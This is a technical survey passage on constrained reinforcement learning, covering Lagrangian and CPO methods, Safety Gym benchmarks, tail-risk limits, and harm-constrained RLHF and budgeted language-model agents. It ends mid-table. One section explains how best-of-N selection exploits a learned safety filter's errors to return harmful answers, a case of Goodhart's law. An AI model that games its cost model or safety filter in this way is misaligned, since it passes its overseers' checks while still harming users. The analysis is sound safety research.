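The Lagrangian method uses the multiplier from the courier example, the price of a unit of cost, and adjusts it as the robot learns. The robot first runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The training program then changes the network's weights a little to increase reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the price. Finally, it updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\bar C-d)\big)$$

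where C̄ is the batch's average cost per episode, d is the budget and α is a small step size. With α = 0.01 and a budget of 25, an average cost of 65 raises the price by 0.4, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

The penalty per unit of cost settles only when the average cost equals the budget, or when the penalty is zero and the average cost is at or below the budget. If touching hazards brings more reward, a robot that is safer than required won't stay that way, because the penalty keeps falling until the robot uses its full budget.

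The multiplier on cost also lags behind the robot's behaviour. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update. It then learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adapt. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need other safeguards.

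### A limit on each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, is meant to keep the policy within its budget throughout training. It chooses each change x to the network's weights by solving a small problem:

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad (\bar C-d)+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

Here g estimates how the reward changes with each weight, and b does the same for the cost. The matrix H measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's choice of actions, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. If a robot has an average cost of 20 and a budget of 25, its policy can be updated with any small change in the weights that is predicted to raise the cost by at most 5. If its average cost is already 25, only changes that are not predicted to raise the cost are allowed.

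The program then checks the proposed step against its sampled data and shortens it until the estimates meet the limits. If no small step can bring the predicted cost within budget, the program takes the step that lowers cost fastest, regardless of its effect on reward. CPO also has a multiplier, but it avoids the lag by computing the multiplier from scratch at every update.

Achiam and colleagues prove that, if the program solves the update exactly before these approximations, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

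$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over again. This leaves a lot of room. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't be more than 100 anyway. The bound would then rule out nothing, so the case for CPO has to rest on how it performs.

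### Opposite results in 2017 and 2019

In the 2017 experiments, robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the simplest robot's cost almost exactly to the limit. A Lagrangian method often went over the limit or stayed too far under it before settling. With fixed penalties, the results were as sensitive to the penalty's size as they were for the courier. When the four-legged robot was penalized 1 per unit of cost, its costs were very high. When the penalty was 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn reward.

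Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite ranking on Safety Gym. They added the Lagrangian penalty to PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that improve a policy in small steps, and compared the results with CPO and the unconstrained versions. The table gives averages over 18 environments with three training runs each, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Method | Reward | Excess over the budget | Cost rate during training |
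| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO ended above the budget on nearly every task, and its average excess was 59% of unconstrained PPO's. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version of CPO used to tighten the constraint. This omission may have contributed, although CPO nearly met its limits without the predictor in 2017.

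The Lagrangian methods ended close to the budget or below it. The excess column counts only cost above 25, so it doesn't show which. For Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no excess and a reward of 0.0. The budget doesn't require the robot to do its task, so a policy that achieves nothing can satisfy it. Without a constraint, Doggo could learn to walk and reach goals, so the optimiser failed to find better policies that the budget may have allowed.

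### Below, at and above the budget

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after one of its main software components stopped receiving updates, and added more robots and tasks, including running under a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved similar tasks to graphics processors, which made it possible to train each policy for 500 million steps and repeat each experiment ten times. It tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a budget of 25.

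With this much training, PPO-Lagrangian kept within the budget in 96% of the 24 cases. FOCOPS, a later method that also limits each policy update, did so in 83%. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings, the cost of both methods stayed close to the limit in most configurations. The update to the penalty on cost should produce this result when touching hazards increases reward, so the optimiser does seem to use most of its budget here. In two of the 24 cases, plain PPO met the budget without any constraint and earned the highest reward of the methods that met it.

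A robot can use its whole budget without finding the best acceptable policy. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward among safe methods in only two cases, while P3O, which raises a penalty when the robot exceeds its limit, had the highest in eight. On one pushing task, changing a training setting unrelated to safety raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

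Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, report less orderly results on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained most policies for one million steps and tested each for 100 episodes. PointGoal1 is a navigation task with hazards, and the other three are running tasks in which each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Rewards are comparable only within a task.

| Task and method | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
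| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1, CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Ant, SAC-Lagrangian | 2909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, SAC-Lagrangian | 1273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian | 3255 | 308 | 597 |

On PointGoal1, the three Lagrangian methods ended at about twice the budget. On a version of the same task, *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a software library for this research, gives a reward of 27.2 and a cost of 46 for TRPO with no constraint. The constrained TRPO did no better on cost. This looks more like a penalty that hadn't yet taken effect than a robot using up its budget, and training was a tenth as long as in the 2019 experiments. Tetteh and Fleming also tested each policy by always taking its average action, whereas training had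 controlled the cost of a policy that varied its actions at random. Training length may not explain everything. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) found that a Lagrangian variant on a racing task exceeded its budget whether the limit was 15, 25 or 35, after the same number of steps.

Ant and Walker2d ended far below the cost budget of 25. Adjusting the penalty on cost would normally push a robot towards the budget if speeding raised its reward, so perhaps speeding raises it very little. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that changing the budget makes little difference to the objective in most of these speed-limit tasks. A budget of 25 lets a robot break the speed limit on one step in forty, which adds little distance, so the robot loses almost nothing by staying below the budget.

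A cost of exactly 25 can also come from the experiment's rules. Some methods in *OmniSafe* end an episode when its cost passes the limit, so their reported cost is exactly 25.00 even though the robot may have been heading straight through a hazard when the episode stopped.

### What an average hides

Suppose a robot completes 95 of 100 episodes without touching a hazard and spends 500 steps in hazards in each of the other five. Its average cost is 5 × 500 / 100 = 25, which exactly meets the budget. A robot that touches a hazard on 25 steps of every episode also meets it exactly. The Lagrangian update doesn't distinguish between the two robots, because it uses only the average cost.

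A probability threshold doesn't solve this. The first robot also meets the requirement "With probability at most 0.05, an episode's cost exceeds 25", and would still meet it if its bad episodes cost 1,000 each. To account for how bad the outcomes are, Tetteh and Fleming use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, here the worst 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is at most 25.

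| Costs in 100 episodes | Average | Share above 25 | Average of the worst 10% | Every episode within 25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 in all | 25 | 0 | 25 | yes |
| 0 in 95, 500 in 5 | 25 | 0.05 | 250 | no |
| 0 in 99, 250 in 1 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 25 | no |

The third robot shows that a limit on tail risk can still allow an episode that costs ten times the budget. The limit applies to an average, and nine episodes with zero cost bring that average down to 25. The third robot's average cost over all episodes is a tenth of the first robot's, so a designer who cares more about total damage than about occasional bad episodes might prefer it, although only the first robot passes every test in the table.

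Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with standard methods on three navigation tasks, and none of these policies was tail-safe. The worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. CPO on PointGoal1 had an acceptable average cost of 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139.

A later set of 38 runs tested four kinds of stricter training on navigation tasks. One raised the penalty on cost according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average, and another predicted the range of possible future costs for each action. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, reward fell towards zero, yet the worst 10% of episodes on PointGoal1 still had costs above about 130. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a button-pressing task, where one version of its method either exceeded the cost limit of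 25 or lost its reward.

The running tasks were much easier. A method that penalises predicted tail cost was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four, and it kept a high reward. Simpler versions also worked, even one that penalised only the average cost, so the tasks seem to explain the difference. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a robot can control its worst episodes when it can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot does this by staying under the speed limit. In one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe, and in another the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

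They checked this by changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 41, 82 and 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and this tail cost rose to 397. But each setting had only one training run, the result for two hazards didn't fit the pattern, and the tail cost was too high even with one hazard. The tested methods failed, but the experiments don't establish whether a better policy exists. In *CRAX*, a robot on a similar task went around most hazards and still reached 31 goals in an episode, compared with 33 for one that drove straight through them.

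### Limits that hold at every moment

Some budgets have no use for averages. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car can't run on expected fuel. They study anytime constraints, under which the total cost so far must stay within the budget B at every step of every run:

$$P\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every step } k\Big)=1$$

The condition covers every step because costs can be negative. Refuelling lowers the total, so a car could end its trip within budget after running out of fuel on the way. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end is enough.

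An agent that knows the present state gains nothing from memory under an average budget, but under an anytime budget it needs to remember the cost it has incurred. For example, suppose a robot has an anytime budget of 1 and two steps to go. On the first step, it incurs a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it does. On the second, it can cross a hazard, which costs 1 and earns 10 points, or wait, which costs and earns nothing. A robot that doesn't remember the first cost can never cross, since its total might reach 2, so it earns nothing. A robot that remembers can cross after a first cost of 0 and earns 5 points on average. Raising the reward for crossing widens this gap without limit, which is the idea behind McMahan and Zhu's proof that policies without memory of past cost can be arbitrarily worse.

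The agent needs only the running total of its costs, not the full history, so McMahan and Zhu make that total part of the state. Starting from a total of 0, they list every pair of state and total that the agent can reach by taking only actions whose possible costs all fit within the budget. Restricted to these pairs, the problem is an ordinary unconstrained MDP, which standard methods can solve.

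Every action the policy might pick must stay within the budget by itself, so the agent can always take whichever of these actions has the highest value. Randomising therefore no longer helps, just as it doesn't under the rule of Ho and colleagues.

The problem is hard because costs can add up to so many different totals. Suppose that at each step a robot may pick up an item, with a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight. Finding the best acceptable policy is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With two or more budgets, it is NP-hard even to find an acceptable policy. McMahan and Zhu round the totals, which gives a fast algorithm for a wide class of problems if the designer lets the robot go slightly over budget.

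If costs can't be negative, the average and every-run limits agree when the budget is zero, because the average can be zero only if the cost is zero on every run, apart from runs with probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets a limit of 0 for all the methods it compares on Safety-Gymnasium. With a positive budget, such as 25, an anytime limit prevents episodes that cost 500, but a reward-maximising robot may still use the full 25 in every episode.

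### Acting on the remaining budget

For larger problems, researchers give the neural network the remaining budget as an input. In Sauté RL, one of the methods Tetteh and Fleming tested, this number starts at 1 and falls by c/25 after each step with cost c. Once it is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward. The remaining budget can't increase during the episode, so if the penalty is the same at every step, the robot has no reason to avoid further hazards, like the courier after its first crash. In *CRAX*, the Sauté version of PPO met the average budget in only 25% of cases, and on most tasks it behaved much like unconstrained PPO.

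Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, remove actions instead of penalising them. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, first learns the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s, written Q*(s,a). With a remaining budget of δ, the agent may choose only from

$$A(s,\delta)=\{a : Q^*(s,a)\le\delta\}$$

The reward plays no part in defining this set. The agent then maximises reward among the remaining actions, without a multiplier. Brahmanage and Kumar train the agent on recorded data, including ship tracks from the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous.

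Subtracting each cost from δ as it occurs enforces the budget when outcomes are certain, but can fail when they depend on chance. Suppose a robot with a budget of 5 can take a step through a door at no cost. Half the time it finds a clear floor, where it can finish at no cost, and half the time it finds clutter, where finishing costs at least 10. The lowest expected cost is 5, so the method allows the step. But in the clutter the robot still has a budget of 5, and no action keeps the expected cost within it. To match the average limit, the budget would have to become 10 in the clutter and 0 on the clear floor, much like the risk-to-go of Chow and Pavone. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a quantity other than the exact remaining budget when outcomes are uncertain.

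*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions as the policy runs. At each step, the shield divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left. If the proposed action would cost more than this share, the shield substitutes a safer one. It lowers the share when traffic is dense or changing quickly. Because no step can use more than what is left, the total can't exceed the budget as long as the cost estimates are right and some action always fits.

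Spreading the budget evenly suits costs that vary by degree, such as Tomashevskiy's measure of how close a car is to its neighbours. It would work strangely in Safety Gym, where each step costs either 0 or 1. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, each step's share starts at 0.025, so the shield would at first block all contact with hazards. If the robot incurred no cost, the share would pass 1 when 24 steps were left, and the robot could then touch a hazard on every remaining step. A robot that slid into a hazard earlier might have no permitted action.

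In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 compared with the same policy running unshielded. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of tracking the budget from the effect of blocking risky actions under a fixed threshold. In tests with moderately changing traffic, the shielded cars came closer to other vehicles or road boundaries than the unshielded cars did in all four tasks. In highway driving, for example, the minimum distance fell from 13.9 to 11.5.

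## Language models trained under harm limits and spending budgets

Researchers who want to limit the harm a language model does train another model to score harm, and set the limit on that score. They do this because harm in text can't be counted directly, the way a simulator can count every time a robot touches a hazard. Resource use is easier to measure, because a program can count exactly how many steps, tool calls or tokens (words and pieces of words) a language model uses when it works as an agent.

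### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers commonly adapt language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. A single preference combines judgments about how helpful and how harmful the responses are, and these can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

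Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked the questions separately. Annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R, and the harm data trained a cost model C by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

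Here y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair, s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other. The other two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they limited the average instead:

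$$\max_\pi\;E[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[C]+d\le 0$$

where d sets how far below zero the average must be. They solved this constrained problem with the Lagrangian method, as Ray and colleagues did for robots.

Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the test prompts. Three rounds of training reduced this to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Training with a fixed penalty for harm, tried at seven different weights, gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The constraint on harm doesn't account for the whole reduction, since each round also brought new annotations, and later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

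Helpfulness training alone can also reduce harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained only on the reward beat its starting point on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF and 82.1% for the paper's method. The reward-only model's average cost was −0.57, so it would have met an average cost limit of zero despite being trained without a constraint. The paper's explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to rise together in text, whereas robots tend to collide more when they move faster.

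### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

The robots' costs were never negative, so an episode could at best use none of the budget. A language model's harmless response can have a cost far below zero, which can offset the cost of a harmful response to another prompt. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is harmful. The model could lower its average further by making the first answer more cautious, but the second would be just as harmful.

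Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), so harmless responses count as zero. As with the robots' budget of zero, the average then meets a limit of zero only if practically every response does. Training scores each response on helpfulness and adds a penalty only if C is above zero. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty's weight never falls.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Responses at or below zero |
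| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, before training | | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below zero, but 23% of its responses had costs above zero. RePO did better on both models, but the cost model that produced these scores also guided the training. On a largely different set of prompts, GPT-4 judged only 72% of responses from the RePO-trained Alpaca model safe, compared with 51% from the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a limit on every response. They don't prove that training meets this limit, and they cap the penalty's weight in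 practice. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also replaces a constraint on the average with constraints on individual samples, but for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses.

Another approach looks at the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the responses of the original and the trained model from lowest cost to highest and compare them rank by rank. Their constraint is

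$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{old}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where Q(q) is the cost at rank q (0.99 means that 99% of responses cost no more), w sets how much each rank matters, and κ is the required improvement. If w covers only the highest ranks, the constraint concerns the conditional value at risk.

The formula does not count ranks at which the new model is worse. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model that lowers the cost of the lower-cost half of its responses by 20 meets the requirement even if its worst responses become more harmful. The proof of reduced risk therefore also requires that no rank counted by w gets worse. In the experiments, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. The seven weightings scored between 88% and 97%, and the one for the worst cases scored highest. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training,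 the worst-case version did slightly better than Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini preferred its responses on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 24.9%, with ties on the rest.

### Guarantees about a learned score

None of these methods checks the finished model before release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a tightened limit. They then run the model on the m reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost,

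$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With δ = 0.1, it releases a model that breaks the limit with probability at most 0.1.

This is a probability threshold on the training procedure. It doesn't mean that at most 10% of responses are harmful, because the limit applies to an average. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts resemble the reserved ones. People looking for weaknesses will try to break the second assumption. In 30 trials, the procedure never released a model that broke the limit, which is just enough to put the failure rate below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In a separate test with one run at each of five limits,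 the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest.

A bigger problem is that a cost limit of zero may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the two terms that use safety labels. Adding the same number to every cost leaves the rankings unchanged, so nothing in this training ties zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee holds for the learned score, but an annotator might still call a response unsafe when its score is below zero.

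Even with the labels, the cost model makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues report that their cost models matched annotators' safety labels on 85% to 96% of test responses, depending on the round. An optimiser can make these errors matter more than their frequency suggests. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate N responses, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the one with the highest reward.

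Suppose that 2% of the responses the filter accepts for some prompt are harmful, and that these score highest because they answer a dangerous question in full. Picking one accepted response at random gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, but picking the highest-scoring of 50 gives one 64% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 50 is harmful. The system still meets its stated requirement, since the filter has approved every answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against learned cost as it generates text, so it too depends on the cost model being right.

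Other recent proofs concern the optimiser. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two algorithms converge to the best acceptable policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the last policy that training produces. This matters because Lagrangian training can alternate between policies on either side of the limit, as the courier did between always and never taking the shortcut, and meet the limit only on average.

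*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the harm limits, including those used only for exploration. Its method estimates how far each policy is from the limits, based on people's judgements of whether responses are safe, and uses the cautious end of each estimate. Safety proofs of this kind assume that these judgements are correct.

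### Web agents with three budgets

*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies average limits to agents that search websites, compare prices and fill in forms. The formulation allows 12 requests per task, 600 milliseconds of latency and a failure cost of 3, each with its own multiplier. Another term penalises the worst failures. The agent with all these terms completed 80.5% of tasks and failed on 12.5%, while an unconstrained agent completed 72.3% and failed on 18.2%.

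The limits themselves are unlikely to explain this gain. A constraint only removes policies from consideration, so the best constrained policy can't complete more tasks than the best unconstrained one. The unconstrained agent must have fallen well short of its best possible policy, and the cost signals may have helped the constrained agent learn. The unconstrained agent made only 10 to 12 requests per task, already within the limit, and the experiments used a looser cap of 35. Its latency was 500 to 600 milliseconds, compared with 600 to 700 for the agent trained with budgets alone. Ma and colleagues don't prove that the trained agent stays within its budgets.

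### Ten ways to charge for overspending

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3.5 language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday digital chores by writing code that operates simulated apps, with a budget of steps, app calls or tokens. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid described in text, with a budget of turns. The prompt gives the total budget, and the agent sees how much is left after each turn. Each resource has its own policy, trained on budgets drawn at random from six values, so it has to handle all six.

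Telling an untrained model its budget achieved little. In AppWorld, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one solved 19%.

A solved task earns 1 point before any penalty, and a failed task earns 0. The table shows how many points a success earns under each design at different levels of spending. The last column shows the average gap between each design's rate of success within budget and the best design's rate at the same budget.

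| Design (name in the paper) | Half the budget | Exactly the budget | 1.5 times the budget | Shortfall (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cut-off (Trunc) | 1 | 1 | run stopped | 7.56 |
| Zero for overspending (Gate) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| −1 for overspending (Gate-Neg) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear cost from the start (Linear-Cost) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Smooth cost from the start (Sigmoid) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 4.31 |
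| Smooth penalty above the budget (Sigmoid-Gate) | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Linear penalty above the budget (Linear-Mag) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 14.01 |
| Exponential decay above the budget (Exp-Mag) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| Price that follows the overspend rate (Rate) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| The same price plus a linear penalty (Dual) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |

Eight of the ten designs treat the budget only as a limit, so a success earns the same reward whether the agent uses half the budget or all of it. The other two, Linear-Cost and Sigmoid, reward using less of the budget, which also makes it worthwhile to give up sooner. Suppose an agent has used half its budget and would need the other half for a last attempt. Under Linear-Cost, stopping earns −0.25, while an attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − 0.5 on average, so the agent should try only if p is above 0.25. Under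 Gate, it should try if it has any chance of success. DeepSeek used a linear cost to train V4.1-Flash, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 used the −1 penalty.

Agents trained on budgets generally used more steps and tokens as the allowance grew, especially on hard tasks, though the number of app calls depended more on the task. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step when allowed 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when allowed 32. Agents whose reward did not depend on the budget made about one call per step under either limit.

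Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but its agents completed fewer tasks. Suppose one more attempt would either solve the task within budget, with probability p, or put the agent over budget. Under Gate, the attempt is worthwhile at any p above zero, but under Gate-Neg it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. A weakness of the hard cut-off was that its agents never saw what happened after the limit, while Gate let a run continue and used the zero reward to discourage the actions that had overspent.

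Rate and Dual come closest to the probability thresholds in PCTL. For each training budget b, they aim for

$$P(\text{spending}>b)\le 0.05$$

Each budget has its own Lagrange multiplier that penalises overspending, so staying within generous budgets can't offset exceeding tight ones. But the probability of overspending is still averaged over tasks, so an agent could use its whole 5% allowance for overspending on the hardest tasks, much as the courier took all its risk in the rain.

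Rate did worse than Dual, probably because of how training compares attempts. The agent attempts the same task eight times with the same budget, and it learns only from differences in reward within that group. If all eight attempts overspend, Rate gives them the same penalty, which cancels out. Dual's linear penalty still favours the attempt that overspent least.

The small gaps in the table are not enough to choose between designs, because most results come from a single training run, and three runs of Linear-Mag differed by about ten percentage points at intermediate budgets. The advantage of the better designs over both the untrained models and budget-blind training is better supported, since it also appeared on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks that the agents had never trained on.

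None of the ten rewards guarantees compliance. Lamb and colleagues cap the prices in Rate and Dual so that solving a task over budget never scores lower than failing within budget. Once a price reaches its cap, the agent may keep overspending in more than 5% of runs. They say that for a strict budget, the designer still has to cut the agent off at the limit. The cut-off enforces the limit however the agent was trained, and training affects only how often the agent finishes before reaching it.

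## A probability threshold written as an obligation in deontic logic

In the cases so far, the requirement was a condition in an optimisation problem. Makarova and Abbas write it as an obligation: a robot ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.5, it reaches the goal and avoids the pit. They then search for the policy with the most reward among those that meet the obligation. But "ought" has a stricter meaning in their logic than in their search, so whether the threshold works as a satisficing requirement depends on which meaning we use.

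### Choices in a tree of histories

The phrase "see to it that" comes from stit logic, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed to describe what agents bring about. Stit logic treats time as a branching tree, in which each point is a moment and each complete branch is a history. An agent can't pick a single history, because chance and other agents also affect what happens. Its action only narrows down the possible histories, so the logic identifies an action with the set of histories it leaves open. The agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history in that set.

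An MDP unrolls into a tree of this kind. For the warehouse robot, the root is the start of the run. Both speeds can lead to a crash or to the halfway point, where the robot picks a speed again. The MDP has a single halfway state, but the tree has two halfway moments, one after a slow first stretch and one after a fast one. Because every choice leaves open a history with a crash, the robot can't see to it that it arrives, but it can see to it that it arrives with probability at least 0.95, for example by driving slowly throughout.

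To define what an agent ought to do, the logic also has to rank actions. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) ranks them by dominance, where one action beats another only if its outcomes are at least as good however things turn out. Dominance can rank few pairs of actions when chance plays a large part. The robot may crash at once after a fast start and get 2 points, fewer than the 3 a slow start can lead to. But a slow start can also end with 1 point and a fast one with 4, so neither dominates.

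Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022), in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, replaced dominance with expected value. They call their logic Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), though they say that the name refers only to the calculation and doesn't commit anyone to an ethical theory. The quality of an action K at moment m is

$$Q(K)=\sum_{m'}\Pr(m'\mid m)\,\max_{K'}Q(K')$$

where m′ ranges over the moments that K can lead to and K′ over the actions available there. At the end of a run, the value of the history takes the place of the maximum. A slow start has a quality of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.98, and a fast start has 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 4 = 3.92. The agent ought to see to it that A if every action of the highest quality guarantees A. Makarova and Abbas use a later version that ranks strategies, which fix an action at every moment. In that version, an agent owes whatever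 holds under all its optimal strategies.

### Reading duties off a reward

The optimal strategies in the tree correspond exactly to the optimal policies of the MDP, so a program can check an obligation without building the tree, which is infinite if runs never end. The program computes the optimal policy, calculates the probability of the event under it, and compares that probability with the threshold. If several policies tie for best, the formula must hold under all of them.

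The policy that maximizes the warehouse robot's reward is "fast, fast", which reaches the goal with probability 0.9216. The robot therefore ought to see to it that P≥0.9(F goal), but has no duty to see to it that P≥0.95(F goal). It also ought to see to it that P≥0.07(F crash), because its optimal policy crashes with probability 0.0784.

A duty to crash is absurd as ethics but useful as a description of the reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that a reward function contains unwritten ethical and social values, and they designed the logic to state these values in a form that a designer can inspect. In their example, a self-driving car is permitted to put others at risk to protect its passengers, and drivers who don't know this can't tell whether it is safe to be near the car. An agent can have thousands of obligations, many of them trivial, such as starting from the starting state, so Shea-Blymyer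 and Abbas use a designer's feedback to search for the interesting ones.

### Whether 0.9 is enough

A designer who cares about safety could measure value by the probability of arriving instead of by points. The optimal policy is then "slow, slow", which arrives with probability 0.9801. The table compares this with the original reward and with a threshold semantics for "ought", in which the acceptable policies are those that arrive with probability at least 0.95.

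| Ought the robot to see to it that... | EAU, value is reward | EAU, value is arriving | Threshold semantics |
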